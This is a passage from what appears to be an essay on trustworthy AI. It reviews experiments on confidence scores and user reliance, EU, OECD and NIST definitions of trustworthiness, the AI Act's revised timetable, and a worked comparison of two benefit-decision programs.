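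Schneier wants assistants whose goals people understand and which do not secretly work for someone else, rather than machines with feelings. He says the market will not provide such assistants by itself, just as it does not provide the safety codes that let people board a plane without worry. The restrictions he proposes would apply to the people and companies that build and control AI.

Carroll and Schneier can therefore largely agree. A developer could leave out artificial goodwill, as Carroll recommends, and still answer to laws that punish it for exploiting its users. Carroll and Schneier would disagree about how much leaving out goodwill protects users, which depends on whether people would trust a plainer assistant less. The research on politeness suggests that people would keep some of their social responses, though probably not all.

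Masotti similarly says that developers must either make their systems trustworthy or stop them from eliciting trust. He also considers programming an assistant so that its displays of emotion always match what it will do. FriendGPT would then promise support only if it was certain to give it. He sees two obstacles. First, the same expression suggests different things in different cultures, so enthusiasm may reassure American users but not Japanese ones. Second, no assistant can keep a promise that its owner decides to break. It is up to the company to solve the second problem, for example by committing to keep the service running. If it won't, it could at least stop its product from promising to be there forever.

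Even if most assistants came to deserve trust, users would still need some way to tell when to rely on one. People would have less reason to check any particular assistant, so a bad one could do more damage before anybody noticed.

### Showing users how confident a model is

Dorsch and Deroy suggested showing people a measure of confidence alongside each result. Two experiments show the uses and limits of such a measure, though both tested simpler programs than today's assistants.

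Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, recruited 72 people online to guess whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, including age and occupation. They gained five cents for a correct answer and lost two for a wrong one. A program that was right about 84% of the time helped them. Some participants also saw how many times out of ten the program was right about similar people. In some versions participants saw the program's prediction, and in others they had to decide whether to let it answer for them without seeing its prediction.

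The scores helped participants trust the program more when it was more confident, even when they couldn't see its prediction. But this was not enough to improve the decisions that participants and the program made together. Each of the eight versions of the experiment had only nine participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement. In a second experiment, explanations of individual predictions had no noticeable effect on whether participants trusted the program at the right times.

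Zhang and colleagues suggest that better decisions require people to know something that makes up for the program's errors. Suppose a program handles 100 cases and is 90% confident in 70 of them and 60% confident in the other 30. If its confidence is accurate, it gets 63 and 18 right, or 81 altogether. A woman follows it in the 70 cases and uses her own judgement in the 30. The total stays at 81 if she is also right 60% of the time in those 30 cases, rises to 87 if she knows something useful and is right 80% of the time, and falls to 78 if she is only guessing and is right half the time. Low confidence is a reason for her to be careful, but departing from the program helps only when her own judgement is better.

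A larger experiment found that people may believe a confidence score without acting on it. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, had 1,224 people predict whether participants in speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. For each of 40 predictions, people made a guess, saw a program's prediction and its confidence, and then made a final choice. The confidence scores were between 50% and 80% for some people and between 80% and 100% for others. Everyone also read that the program had been right either 60% or 90% of the time on earlier data. After 20 predictions, they learned that it had been right either 55% or 95% of the time so far.

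The table gives results from the first 20 predictions, for people whose program turned out to be right 55% of the time. The figures are Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Measure of trust | High confidence compared with low | Stated accuracy of 90% compared with 60% |
|---|---|---|
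| Belief that the predictions were correct | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| How often the final choice matched the program's | 0.12 (uncertain) | 0.17 |
| How often people switched to the program's answer | 0.15 (uncertain) | 0.17 |
| Trust that people reported afterwards | no clear effect | 0.37 |

Rechkemmer and Yin compared people who saw generally high confidence scores with people who saw generally low ones. High scores made people think the predictions were more accurate, but had no reliable effect on whether they followed them. This can be consistent with the results of Zhang and colleagues, who compared more and less confident predictions by the same program. A confidence score may be more useful for deciding which of a program's predictions to doubt than for deciding how much to rely on the program overall.

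Neither experiment strongly supports relying on a confidence score alone. Helping people understand a program's overall accuracy may not solve the problem either. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, found that familiar analogies could make a program's stated accuracy easier to grasp, but this did not necessarily lead people to rely on the program more appropriately or perform better with it.

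Honest confidence scores may not produce the best results. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes research in which people made more accurate decisions when a program appeared more confident than it really was. This could happen if people are too reluctant to follow a program that is better than they are. But exaggerating the program's confidence to correct for that reluctance is deceptive, and it would do harm wherever the program was worse than they were. People usually expect trustworthy AI to provide both honesty and good results, but this finding suggests the two can conflict. The paper also describes the relationship between calibration, decisions and trust as relatively under-explored, so any conclusion about it should be tentative.

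### From trustworthy to trusted

Many programmes for trustworthy AI, including official ones, assume that if developers make systems more trustworthy, people will trust them more, use them more and benefit as a result. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues distinguish between trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour. Each step in that assumption therefore needs its own evidence.

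People respond to a system's performance when they learn about it. In Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, some people first learned that their program was right 95% of the time, and others that theirs was right only 55% of the time. Everyone then saw the same 20 predictions in the second half, but the first group trusted their program more. This gives the first link some support where trustworthiness means visible accuracy.

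Trust can also rise when the system has not improved. The people who read that a program was 90% accurate trusted it more than those who read that it was 60% accurate, though both groups saw the same predictions. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, explain that users judge a system by cues, such as documentation or features of its interface, which may not reflect what the system is like. They cite an earlier survey of 2,500 people about how they judged websites, in which people most often mentioned how the design looked. Liao and Sundar recommend cues that are expensive to produce, because deceptive developers would find those harder to fake.

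They also describe a test for whether trust is warranted, in which researchers would change how trustworthy a system really is and see whether users' trust changed too. By this test, a rise in trust after a company redesigned its website would not be evidence for the first link.

Some features that make AI more trustworthy may reduce people's trust in it. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) report that explanations do not consistently increase trust and in many cases decrease it. That may be a good result, because an explanation that exposes a program's mistakes ought to make people more wary. But a company that wants customers to trust its product would have a reason not to provide explanations.

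### From trusted to used

The claim that people will not use AI unless they trust it is common, but researchers have rarely studied it. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (Knowles, Richards and Kroeger, 2022) examined a collection of writing on the subject and found that only 16% of it dealt with the consequences of trust or distrust.

They think the claim may well be true of organisations deciding whether to buy a system. It is less convincing for employees, who may have to use whatever their employer has bought, and it hardly applies to people affected by a system they did not choose to use. For example, Allegheny County will score a family with its child-welfare tool even if the family completely distrusts it.

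People can use AI without trusting it. Baltes and colleagues point out that many software developers distrust the accuracy of AI assistants but adopt them anyway. A programmer with a deadline may accept a suggestion she doubts because she can test it later, or because she has no time to write her own.

Some studies measure trust in a way that hides such cases. Baltes and colleagues criticise studies of programming assistants, including some by employees of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, that treat a high rate of accepted suggestions as trust. If accepting a suggestion counts as trusting the assistant, trust and use go together by definition, and the studies can't show that one leads to the other.

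Surveys of attitudes avoid this error but have a different weakness. A survey could find that people who say they trust AI also use it more, but it would not show whether they use AI because they trust it or trust it because it has worked for them. Knowles and colleagues note that people typically gain trust slowly through direct experience, which makes the second explanation at least as plausible. Showing that trust increases use would require something like an experiment that raised trust in a system without improving the system or making it easier to use, then recorded how much people used it over the following months.

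### From used to useful

Relying more on an AI system helps people when it does better than they would without it. Zhang and colleagues discuss an experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan on detecting deception, in which a program was right 87% of the time and people working alone 51%. Showing people the program's predictions, its accuracy and various explanations led them to accept its advice more often and make better decisions. Because the gap was so large, almost anything that persuaded people to follow the program would have helped them.

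But participants became more willing to accept the program's advice whether it was right or wrong. They had learned to defer to it, while a child-welfare screener needs calibrated reliance. The extra deference might have gained them nothing if the program had been no better than they were, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, and it would have led to more mistakes if the program had been worse.

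Distrust can also do good. Knowles and colleagues argue that it often signals that something important is at stake, and that it can push developers who take it seriously to correct a system. People can keep using a system they are wary of. A programmer who tests every suggestion from her assistant may catch errors that a more trusting colleague would miss, and if she reports them, the developer can fix them for both users.

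## What the answer changes in policies for trustworthy AI

Governments that promote trustworthy AI usually want AI to do less harm, and want people and companies to use it more. The word "trustworthy" covers both aims. Whether the term means more than "reliable" therefore affects what officials test, whom they hold responsible and how they judge a policy's success.

### What official texts mean by "trustworthy"

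*Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), by the European Commission's expert group, says that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. Its seven requirements cover human control over AI, safe and robust technology, privacy, transparency, fairness to different groups, the good of society and the environment, and accountability. Trustworthiness is the group's goal, but the group also uses the word as a label for many other goals. A country could protect privacy or the environment without thinking that either had much to do with trust.

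The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts more weight on how widely people use AI. Its purpose, according to the European Commission's *Article 1* page, is partly to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence" while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. This could mean that lawmakers want people to adopt only trustworthy AI, or that they want to make AI trustworthy so that people will adopt it. The Commission had the second aim in its 2020 White Paper on AI, which called lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI". Article 1 lists no features of trustworthy AI. The Act's detailed requirements apply to "high-risk" systems and deal with problems such as bias, inaccuracy, unpredictable behaviour and lack of transparency.

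The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI in 2019. The OECD's principles include inclusivity, transparency, robustness and accountability, according to the entry *OECD AI Principles (May 2024 update)* in the policy database AGORA. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) aims to foster "innovation and trust in AI" by promoting responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI. The OECD therefore treats trustworthiness largely as a means to trust.

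The *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary framework for organisations from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the others. It also says that making AI more trustworthy "can reduce negative AI risks", so for NIST trustworthiness is mainly a means of managing risk.

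All of these lists include reliability or robustness along with other items, so officials in Europe and the United States evidently think that "trustworthy" means more than "reliable". The lists are weaker evidence that the other items have anything in common. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework, which NIST is now revising. The EU's expert group had listed diversity and environmental well-being as requirements. There may be good reasons to include or omit such items, but nobody could derive them from the meaning of "trustworthy". Simion and Kelp raised this problem when they complained that official lists include no justification for their contents.

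### The AI Act's timetable after July 2026

Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the main dates are now:

- 2 December 2026: a new ban begins on AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.
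- 2 December 2027: the duties begin for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, which include deciding who is eligible for public benefits.
- 2 August 2028: the duties begin for high-risk AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.
- 2 August 2030: high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply, even if they were on the market before the duties began.

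Other systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless someone significantly changes their design. A bank could go on using an old credit-scoring program for years without meeting the requirements. The exemption spares companies the cost of certifying products they have already sold. But as a policy for trustworthy AI, it is hard to defend on any of the accounts of trustworthiness, because a program can become less reliable without any change in its design, for example when different kinds of people start applying for loans.

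### Whether trustworthy means acceptably risky

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, argue that the European Commission confused trustworthiness with acceptable risk in its 2021 proposal for the Act. They did not examine the final law. The proposal banned AI practices whose risks were "unacceptable" and required any risk remaining in a high-risk system to be "acceptable". Each high-risk system would need an assessment before it went on sale, which in many cases its developer could carry out.

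Their first objection is about who decides what is acceptable. Suppose a program wrongly refuses benefits to one disabled claimant in 20. Engineers can measure that rate, but they have no special expertise in whether claimants should have to put up with it. The proposal left such judgements mainly to developers, who have a financial interest in the answer, and defined no role for the people a system makes decisions about.

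Laux and colleagues also think trustworthiness depends on continuing checks, communication and accountability, both for the system and for the institution using it, so they object to treating it as something an assessor can establish once. This fits the institutional account well, but a defender of reliability can agree with much of it. An assessment before sale is evidence about the conditions the assessor considered, while counterfactual reliability also covers conditions that may arise only later.

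Their third objection is that the public may not trust a system just because experts find its risk acceptable. Researchers have found that trust in institutions and acceptance of risk tend to go together, but they don't know which causes the other. If trust leads to acceptance, people will accept the risks of AI only if they already trust the regulators. If acceptance leads to trust, the public's own opinion of AI matters more, and it may differ greatly from the experts'.

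*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* offers a more favourable reading of the Act, in which risk is the basis for giving the public "proxies of trustworthiness". One proxy is the CE marking, which shows that a high-risk system conforms to the Act. People who cannot examine a system themselves can rely on the mark, and regulators oversee the process behind it. On this reading, acceptable risk is part of the evidence for trustworthiness rather than its definition.

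This answers the charge of confusion fairly well, but the mark is useful only if bad systems seldom get it. Laux and colleagues point out that under the proposal, developers could choose the outside body that assessed them and would pay it a fee. An assessor that wanted more work from a large developer would have a reason to be lenient. This matters even to someone who cares only about reliability, because lenient assessments would let unreliable systems get the mark.

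Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) criticise the proposal's test for a different reason. They think its standard for acceptable risk is unworkable and that a test of reasonableness would serve trustworthiness better. Such a test would still require a value judgement, but it could make developers defend that judgement instead of presenting it as a technical result.

Lawmakers later addressed part of the criticism. The final Act keeps the test of acceptable risk, but it adds a right that was not in the proposal. People affected by certain high-risk decisions can now demand an explanation from the organisation that used the system. On the institutional account this is a real improvement, because those people have a specific claim against an identifiable organisation.

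### Trust as a means to uptake

*Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics* (Reinhardt, 2022) analysed roughly 100 guidelines and found that most of them treat trust as a means to an end. In its framework, for example, the Australian government lists benefits that AI could bring to the economy and the environment, then says that citizens will need to trust AI applications for the country to achieve them. Few guidelines warn against trusting too much. Most focus on how organisations can gain people's trust, and pay little attention to those people, who may have good reasons to withhold it.

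Some critics go further and say that governments and companies have begun to treat trust as a resource to extract. Many AI systems need large amounts of data, much of it from the people who use them, so a trusting population is useful as a source of data. In 2017 the Nordic Council of Ministers described public trust in government as "perhaps the most important resource in the Nordic societies". The remark is harmless in itself, since countries probably do benefit when people trust their governments. But officials who think of trust as a resource may see distrust as an obstacle and not ask whether AI has earned the public's trust.

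Officials might also raise trust without improving anything. In a Japanese study that Laux and colleagues review, people were more likely to trust an AI-assisted nursing care plan over one made without AI if they were assured that a human was still involved in the decision. Laux and colleagues warn that such an assurance could raise trust even if the human had little or no effect on the outcome. A regulator who measured only trust would count the assurance as a success.

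Treating trust as a means isn't necessarily a mistake. The arguments that trust is valuable for its own sake concern friends, neighbours and others who can deserve respect, and they give little reason to value trust in present AI for its own sake. What matters is the goal that trust serves. Suppose a program is worse at assessing disability than the staff it would replace. A regulator who wants claimants to get correct decisions should be glad if the staff distrust the program, while one who wants the program adopted would have a reason to overcome their distrust.

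Adding AI to a service may also not make people more willing to use it. In an American experiment that Laux and colleagues describe, people accepted that an algorithmic judge might be faster and cheaper than a human one, but were less willing to submit a case to a court that used it. Another study found that people gave more weight to advice from algorithms than to advice from human experts. None of the experiments and surveys in Laux and colleagues' review had participants from the EU, so they are weak evidence of how Europeans will react to the Act.

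### Objections to the label

Reinhardt's other main complaint is that "trustworthiness" has become an umbrella term for almost everything that people consider good. No single principle is listed in all the guidelines as making AI trustworthy, and few guidelines say what to do when principles conflict. For instance, a hospital can't both publish every detail of the cases a program learned from and keep those patients' records private. A program that did well on one of these principles and badly on the other might count as trustworthy under some guidelines but not others.

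This is a fair criticism of many guidelines, although the EU's expert group does discuss such conflicts. It says developers should not proceed with a system in its current form if no ethically acceptable compromise exists. Bareis, in *The trustification of AI*, assigns decisions about trade-offs to governance, one of his four dimensions of trustworthy AI. The others are how users perceive AI, the network of people and companies around it, and the stories people tell about it. Assigning these decisions to governance seems right, but it also means that calling a system trustworthy cannot replace making them.

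A different objection applies to any label that describes AI with a quality of agents, such as "trustworthy AI", "responsible AI" or "caring AI". Most people will hear the label without reading the policy behind it, and some may conclude that the machine itself is trustworthy or responsible. If it then fails, they may get angry at the machine rather than blame its developer. They may also feel betrayed by the machine, even though it cannot betray anyone. Companies may find it cheaper to make a product seem human than to behave responsibly.

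Supporters of the label can reply that the policies cover developers and regulators as well as machines, and that few officials think software has a conscience. This doesn't address the objection, which is about people who know only the policies' names. But the objection lacks evidence. People do ascribe more responsibility to machines that seem human, but when philosophers made this objection in 2024, nobody had tested whether the words "trustworthy AI" had any such effect. Changing the wording would at least be easy. Policymakers could call systems "reliable", "safe" or "explainable", which is close to Dorsch and Deroy's rule, and describe the organisations responsible for them as "trustworthy about AI".

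In *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (Freiman 2022), the philosopher Ori Freiman traces objections of this kind to the premise that trust requires a human quality that machines lack. He still expects people to keep using the term "trustworthy AI", and he is probably right, since it is now part of a European law. Regulators who can't change the term can still specify, each time they use it, what a system must do and who is accountable for it.

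Broniatowski, Joubin and colleagues (2026), in *The epistemologies of trust*, doubt that a better definition would end the confusion. They describe "trust" as a "boundary object", a term that different groups share but interpret differently. They distinguish four worldviews. Technocrats see trust as something to measure, while people with a relational view see it as part of a social contract. People with a critical view ask who has power over whom, and pragmatists look to everyday checking. The paper recommends a pluralistic approach that acknowledges the contradictions among these worldviews.

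Pluralism is a sensible explanation of why committees agree on the phrase "trustworthy AI" and disagree about what it requires. But it doesn't help an official decide which system to buy when the views support different ones, such as when one program scores better on tests and another gives people more power to challenge it.

### What each view would have a regulator do

The four views about the value of trustworthiness would give a regulator different aims, and so different things to measure.

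| View | What to aim at | What to measure | What to call it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability is enough | Consistent success, including in unfamiliar cases | Failure rates by task and by group of people | Reliable AI |
| Trustworthiness is a disposition to meet obligations | Systems that do what their function or role requires | Failure rates for each obligation, with thresholds that suit the context | AI that is trustworthy for a stated task |
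| Trustworthiness belongs to people and institutions | Organisations that decide fairly and answer for their decisions | Audit results, reasons given, complaints heard and errors put right | Trustworthy use of AI |
| Trustworthiness is worth having for its own sake | Protecting relationships in which people deserve one another's trust | No standard measure | Trustworthy people |

A regulator who thinks reliability is enough for trustworthiness can still keep the rest of the EU's list. She can require privacy and environmental protection as separate requirements, each with its own justification. She would also measure fairness partly by comparing failure rates across groups. But she would stop assuming that all these goods together form one property of the system.

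Under the obligation account, she would replace the single list with a separate one for each kind of system. Separate lists are more precise, but they don't cover cases where a system's function is itself the problem, as with YouTube's recommender. To limit conspiracy videos, she would need another justification, such as the harm to viewers.

Purves and colleagues' three institutional conditions would shift much of her attention from developers to the organisations that use AI. She might license a program for one parole board and not for another, because only one of them lets prisoners check their records. She would need to be careful with her measures, because few complaints could mean either that an office seldom makes mistakes or that nobody knows how to complain.

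The view that trustworthiness is worth having for its own sake is the least useful for setting standards for current AI. It would matter more in deciding where to use AI at all. A health ministry that accepted it might keep doctors in long-term contact with chronically ill patients even after AI had taken over most diagnosis.

### Ten thousand benefit decisions

In a hypothetical case, a benefits office has to choose between two programs for deciding claims. Program X makes 500 errors in 10,000 decisions, and claimants can't appeal. Program Y makes 700 errors in the same number of decisions, but claimants can appeal, and appeals correct 150 of them. That leaves 550, so X is better by 50 if the office only counts errors.

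Someone who thinks reliability is enough will start from that count, but has reason to ask what kinds of error the programs make. Claimants appeal against refusals and hardly ever against money they should not have received. Suppose X's errors are 400 wrongful refusals and 100 wrongful payments, while Y's are 500 and 200. After appeals, Y leaves 350 wrongful refusals and 200 wrongful payments. If a wrongful refusal does harm R and a wrongful payment does harm P, the totals are:

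X: 400R + 100P

Y: 350R + 200P

Y does less harm if R is more than twice P. R could easily be that large, since a refusal may leave a family unable to pay its rent, while a wrongful payment costs the public some money. The 150 people who won their appeals also had to wait, so R would have to be somewhat larger. So even on the reliability view, an office can't choose between the programs without deciding how bad each kind of error is.

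Appeals may also help the office find out why its program fails. Suppose successful appeals expose a recurring fault, and repairing it cuts Y's errors by 10%, to 630. If appeals still correct the same share, they will correct 135 of these, leaving 495, five fewer than X. This argument for Y depends only on reliability. A defender of X could answer that the office might find faults just as well by checking a random sample of decisions, which would also catch wrongful payments that nobody appeals.

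On Simion and Kelp's account, X is more trustworthy than Y in deciding claims correctly, since it succeeds 95% of the time and Y 93%. But suppose explaining refusals is also part of the job, and only Y does it. If the context requires explanations and at least 90% accuracy, Y is trustworthy enough and X is not. If it requires explanations and at least 95% accuracy, neither program is. The account shows what the office needs to decide, but the answer depends on thresholds set by the context.

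The institutional account gives the clearest reason to choose Y. Under X, 500 people get wrong decisions and no one has to listen to them. Neither they nor the claimants X rightly refuses can find out the reasons. Under Y, the office owes all of them a hearing. A public body with power over people's incomes arguably ought to provide one even when it has made no mistake.

But choosing Y for the sake of this right means accepting 50 more wrong decisions, and a hearing that failed to help is little comfort to the people affected. Y would be hard to defend on this ground if it left 2,000 errors. The case for Y is also weaker if most of the 150 successful appellants had a lawyer or a well-educated relative to help them. To be trustworthy, an office would have to make sure that claimants without such help could use the appeals too.

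Anyone who values trustworthiness for its own sake has little reason to prefer either program in itself, because neither cares about claimants. They might still prefer Y if an appeal brought claimants before an official who listened to them and took their word seriously, but that reason would disappear if a second program decided the appeals.

The office could also use X and allow appeals. If appeals corrected about 21% of X's errors, the same share as for Y, they would correct roughly 107 errors.

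| | X without appeals | Y with appeals | X with appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors at first | 500 | 700 | 500 |
| Errors that appeals correct | 0 | 150 | 107 |
| Errors left | 500 | 550 | 393 |

On these figures, all the views can support using X if people can appeal its decisions, though the obligation account also requires X, or the staff using it, to explain refusals. As with the parole board, an appeal would help only if officials could find out how X reached its result, so the office should make access to X's records a condition of the contract.

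### Policies that every view supports

Regulators could adopt many useful policies without settling the dispute. All the views support testing AI on unfamiliar cases and on different groups of people, and repeating the tests while the system is in use. They also support using assessors who do not depend on the developer for their next contract. Public authorities should keep records that allow someone to reconstruct a decision. Reliability alone justifies each of these policies. On the institutional account, they also help an organisation answer to the people it has affected.

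None of the views supports treating uptake, or the public's reported trust, as proof that AI is trustworthy. Uptake may rise because a system is good, because it is cheap or because people have no alternative. The Commission would learn more about whether the Act has worked from how often high-risk systems fail, whom the failures affect and what happens afterwards.

The disagreement returns when errors become very rare. Suppose the benefits office improved X until it made 5 errors in 10,000 decisions. Appeals would correct about one of the five, perhaps after thousands of hearings. A regulator who cared only about reliability could reasonably close the appeals office and spend the money on further tests. On the institutional account, the benefits office would still owe reasons to everyone it refused, including those it refused correctly, though it might find a cheaper way to give them.
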